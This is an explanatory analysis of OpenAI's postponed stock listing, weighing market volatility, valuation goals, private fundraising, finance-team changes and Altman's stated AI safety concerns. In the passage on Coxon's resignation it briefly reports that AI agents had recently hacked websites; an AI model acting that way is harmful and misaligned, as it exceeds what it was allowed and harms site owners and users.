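Separate goals like those the spokesman mentioned are easier to maintain at a private company, which can set one group of targets for its staff and another for its investors. Investors hold a listed company to the forecasts it publishes, as they did with Pivotal and DocuSign.

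### The draft S-1 and the first reports of a delay

OpenAI announced its confidential draft S-1 on June 8 because it expected the news to leak, according to its statement *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It said "it may be a while" before a listing because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company." The draft would let it go public sooner if that proved better. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were already working on the possible offering.

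The statement did not explain what would be easier as a private company. *The real reason not to IPO* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor opinion piece from September, starts from the point that OpenAI and Anthropic were once research laboratories with no Wall Street analysts to satisfy. Freedom from quarterly scrutiny may well have been part of what OpenAI had in mind.

The Journal's January article had mentioned Musk's lawsuit among the difficulties facing a listing. In May a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, so the trial does not explain why OpenAI did not list after that.

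The New York Times reported on June 25, 17 days after OpenAI announced the draft, that the company was leaning toward a listing in 2027. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) describes the recent IPO of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, as a leading consideration. SpaceX had raised $85 billion, and its valuation rose to $1.8 trillion before the shares quickly tumbled. Bloomberg also reported on June 25 that OpenAI was considering a delay because technology shares were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026).

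The other reason was OpenAI's valuation. Altman was holding out for $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. That was about 17% more than the $852 billion valuation at which OpenAI had raised money in March.

The delay worried some of OpenAI's backers. SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to the company, partly with a $40 billion loan due by March 2027. SoftBank's shares fell more than 12% the day after the reports, according to Quartz (2026). A listing would have given SoftBank a market price for its stake, which would probably have made it easier to borrow against the shares or sell some of them.

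Some observers thought OpenAI needed to list soon. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* quotes one, Rolfes, who argued that a delay would hurt OpenAI more than anyone else because it was under pressure to raise capital and needed public investors to cover its losses. OpenAI's finances later in the year supported only part of this argument. The company found private money harder to raise than it had hoped, but it didn't run short of cash.

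### From "2027, or sooner" to "not 2026"

Friar told employees at a meeting on August 19 that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027," as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). CNBC learned of her remarks from two people familiar with them. She said the listing could come sooner if the business kept growing fast, and that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. She described an IPO as "another fundraise" and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Anthropic had just passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time.

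On September 11 Altman ruled out a listing that year, telling Fortune, "I would say not 2026." He thought concerns about AI safety made it "an ill-advised moment to go public." *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called this the first on-the-record confirmation, since Friar's remarks had reached the press only through unnamed employees or others who knew of them.

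Three days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. AI agents had also recently hacked websites. Altman argued that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest, and said this was one reason it had kept its complicated structure. A listing would add many shareholders who might object to such decisions.

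In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) accepted that the fears were valid but wondered whether executives found it easier to discuss a future catastrophe than their present problems.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeated the new date at a Journal conference on November 4. He said he believed the company would be ready in 2027 and, when asked, said it could go public that year (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December 1 the reported target was the first half of 2027. PitchBook had earlier judged the middle or end of 2027 more realistic, because investors would need several more quarters of results to see whether OpenAI could generate cash from its infrastructure.

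### Raising money privately instead

OpenAI could delay the IPO because it had another source of money. The funding round it announced in February grew from $110 billion to $122 billion by the end of March. Press reports value the company at either $730 billion, which excludes the new money, or $852 billion, which includes it.

It began discussing another round in September:

| 2026 | Amount | Valuation | Result |
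|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | $122 billion | $852 billion | Completed |
| September proposal | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | OpenAI reduced both figures |
| Reported December 1 | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Incomplete |

Investors had started the September talks by proposing a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. The company pointed to growing demand for Codex, its programming tool, and to its latest models. By December it was seeking only slightly more than the investors' first offer.

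EconoTimes reported that OpenAI lowered its targets because investors showed less interest than it expected. OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by December 2, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), though no better-established outlet appears to have reported that figure.

A person familiar with the September talks told Bloomberg that the new funding round could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters. A delay of that length from the fourth quarter of 2026 would put the listing in the first half of 2027, the target reported in December. Kitson also described the round as a cushion in case the 2027 listing slipped.

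OpenAI was not about to run out of money. It expected to use up $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned, but a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). If all of that was cash, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate, but much less if computing spending approached the planned average of $120 billion a year and revenue did not keep up.

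### Changes around the finance team

Since August 2025 Friar has reported to one of Altman's subordinates, a change The Information called a demotion. Her new manager was probably Fidji Simo, who oversaw product and business operations. Altman also left Friar out of some discussions about infrastructure and capital. This was probably awkward for Gaylor, who handles capital strategy under Friar.

The management team changed several times during 2026. In April Simo took medical leave, and Brad Lightcap, another senior executive, moved to special projects. OpenAI added two bankers to its boards in July. CNBC reported that by August a run of executive departures had made some investors nervous.

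In April, The Information's Martin Peers doubted that Altman and Friar could credibly present an IPO to investors together, and thought Friar might lose her job. She was still CFO in September, when Estrada expected her to play a leading role in the listing. There is no sign that any of these changes caused the delay, though a company would normally want a settled management team before its roadshow.

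### Which reasons explain the delay

The stock market is a good explanation for OpenAI's change of plan in June, but a weaker one for why it didn't list later in the year. Anthropic sold its shares above the original price range in November, and on December 4 they were trading 45% above the IPO price, so investors were clearly willing to buy shares in a large AI developer. OpenAI's executives couldn't have known this in September, when Ma described markets as still choppy.

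Altman's wish for a higher price also fits the events of June better than those of September. A higher valuation would have increased the existing owners' stakes only modestly. If OpenAI sold $60 billion of new shares at a valuation of $852 billion, the buyers would own 6.6% of the company, compared with 5.7% at $1 trillion. But a price close to that of the last private round would have left that round's investors with little profit, and after SpaceX's fall they had reason to fear a loss.

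By mid-September, Altman had just ruled out an IPO that year, even though investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, above his reported goal of $1 trillion. An offer from a few private investors doesn't guarantee the same price in a much larger public sale, but it suggests that reaching $1 trillion was no longer the main obstacle to an IPO.

Slow growth was one of Friar's concerns in the spring, but OpenAI was growing fast when Altman postponed the listing. Annualized revenue rose 20% between June and July, and Friar said revenue from business customers rose 32%. Growth between the second and third quarters was about 50%, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

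Revenue growth stalled only afterwards. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below OpenAI's internal plan, which implies a target of about $62 billion. People familiar with the company partly blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

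This slowdown cannot have caused the original postponement, but it could cause another. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $13.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue for all of 2025. On December 6, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users. If the report is right, management now sees sales as the main thing to improve before a listing.

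OpenAI's spending commitments gave it a reason to list early, because it needed money to pay for them, but they also made its shares harder to sell, because investors would want evidence that revenue could cover the cost. The $122 billion it raised from private investors made the need for money less urgent in 2026, which helped Friar's case for waiting.

Safety was the reason Altman gave most clearly, but it came up too late to explain the original change of plan. The New York Times reported the move toward 2027 in June, and Friar told staff to expect a 2027 listing in August, weeks before Coxon resigned. However, Friar had left open a listing in 2026, which Altman ruled out in September. He may have been sincere about safety and also glad, for other reasons, to have more time.

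The Information in April and the Journal in May were the main publications to mention accounting and financial procedures. Both also mentioned worries about spending, so neither attributed Friar's doubts to the accounts alone. The June reports emphasized markets and valuation. In September, Altman said OpenAI would list when it was ready, referring to the company's relationship with society.

Friar's August remarks suggest that accounting was no longer the main constraint. She said OpenAI might list before 2027 if it kept growing fast, and growth would not have made that possible unless the accounts could be ready by December. But she may have been trying to reassure her staff, and finance chiefs rarely tell a whole company that their accounts aren't ready.

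Unfinished finance work was probably a secondary reason for the delay. It seems to have mattered most in the spring, when Dale had been at OpenAI for only a few weeks or months. The SEC's comments on the draft S-1 could change this judgment if they include serious accounting questions.

Dale could help address Friar's reported concern about reporting standards. Gaylor's work relates to more of the other reasons, because her area includes planning, private fundraising and investors' confidence. Neither could stabilize the stock market or settle the public argument about AI safety, and the decision to commit $600 billion to computing power was largely Altman's.
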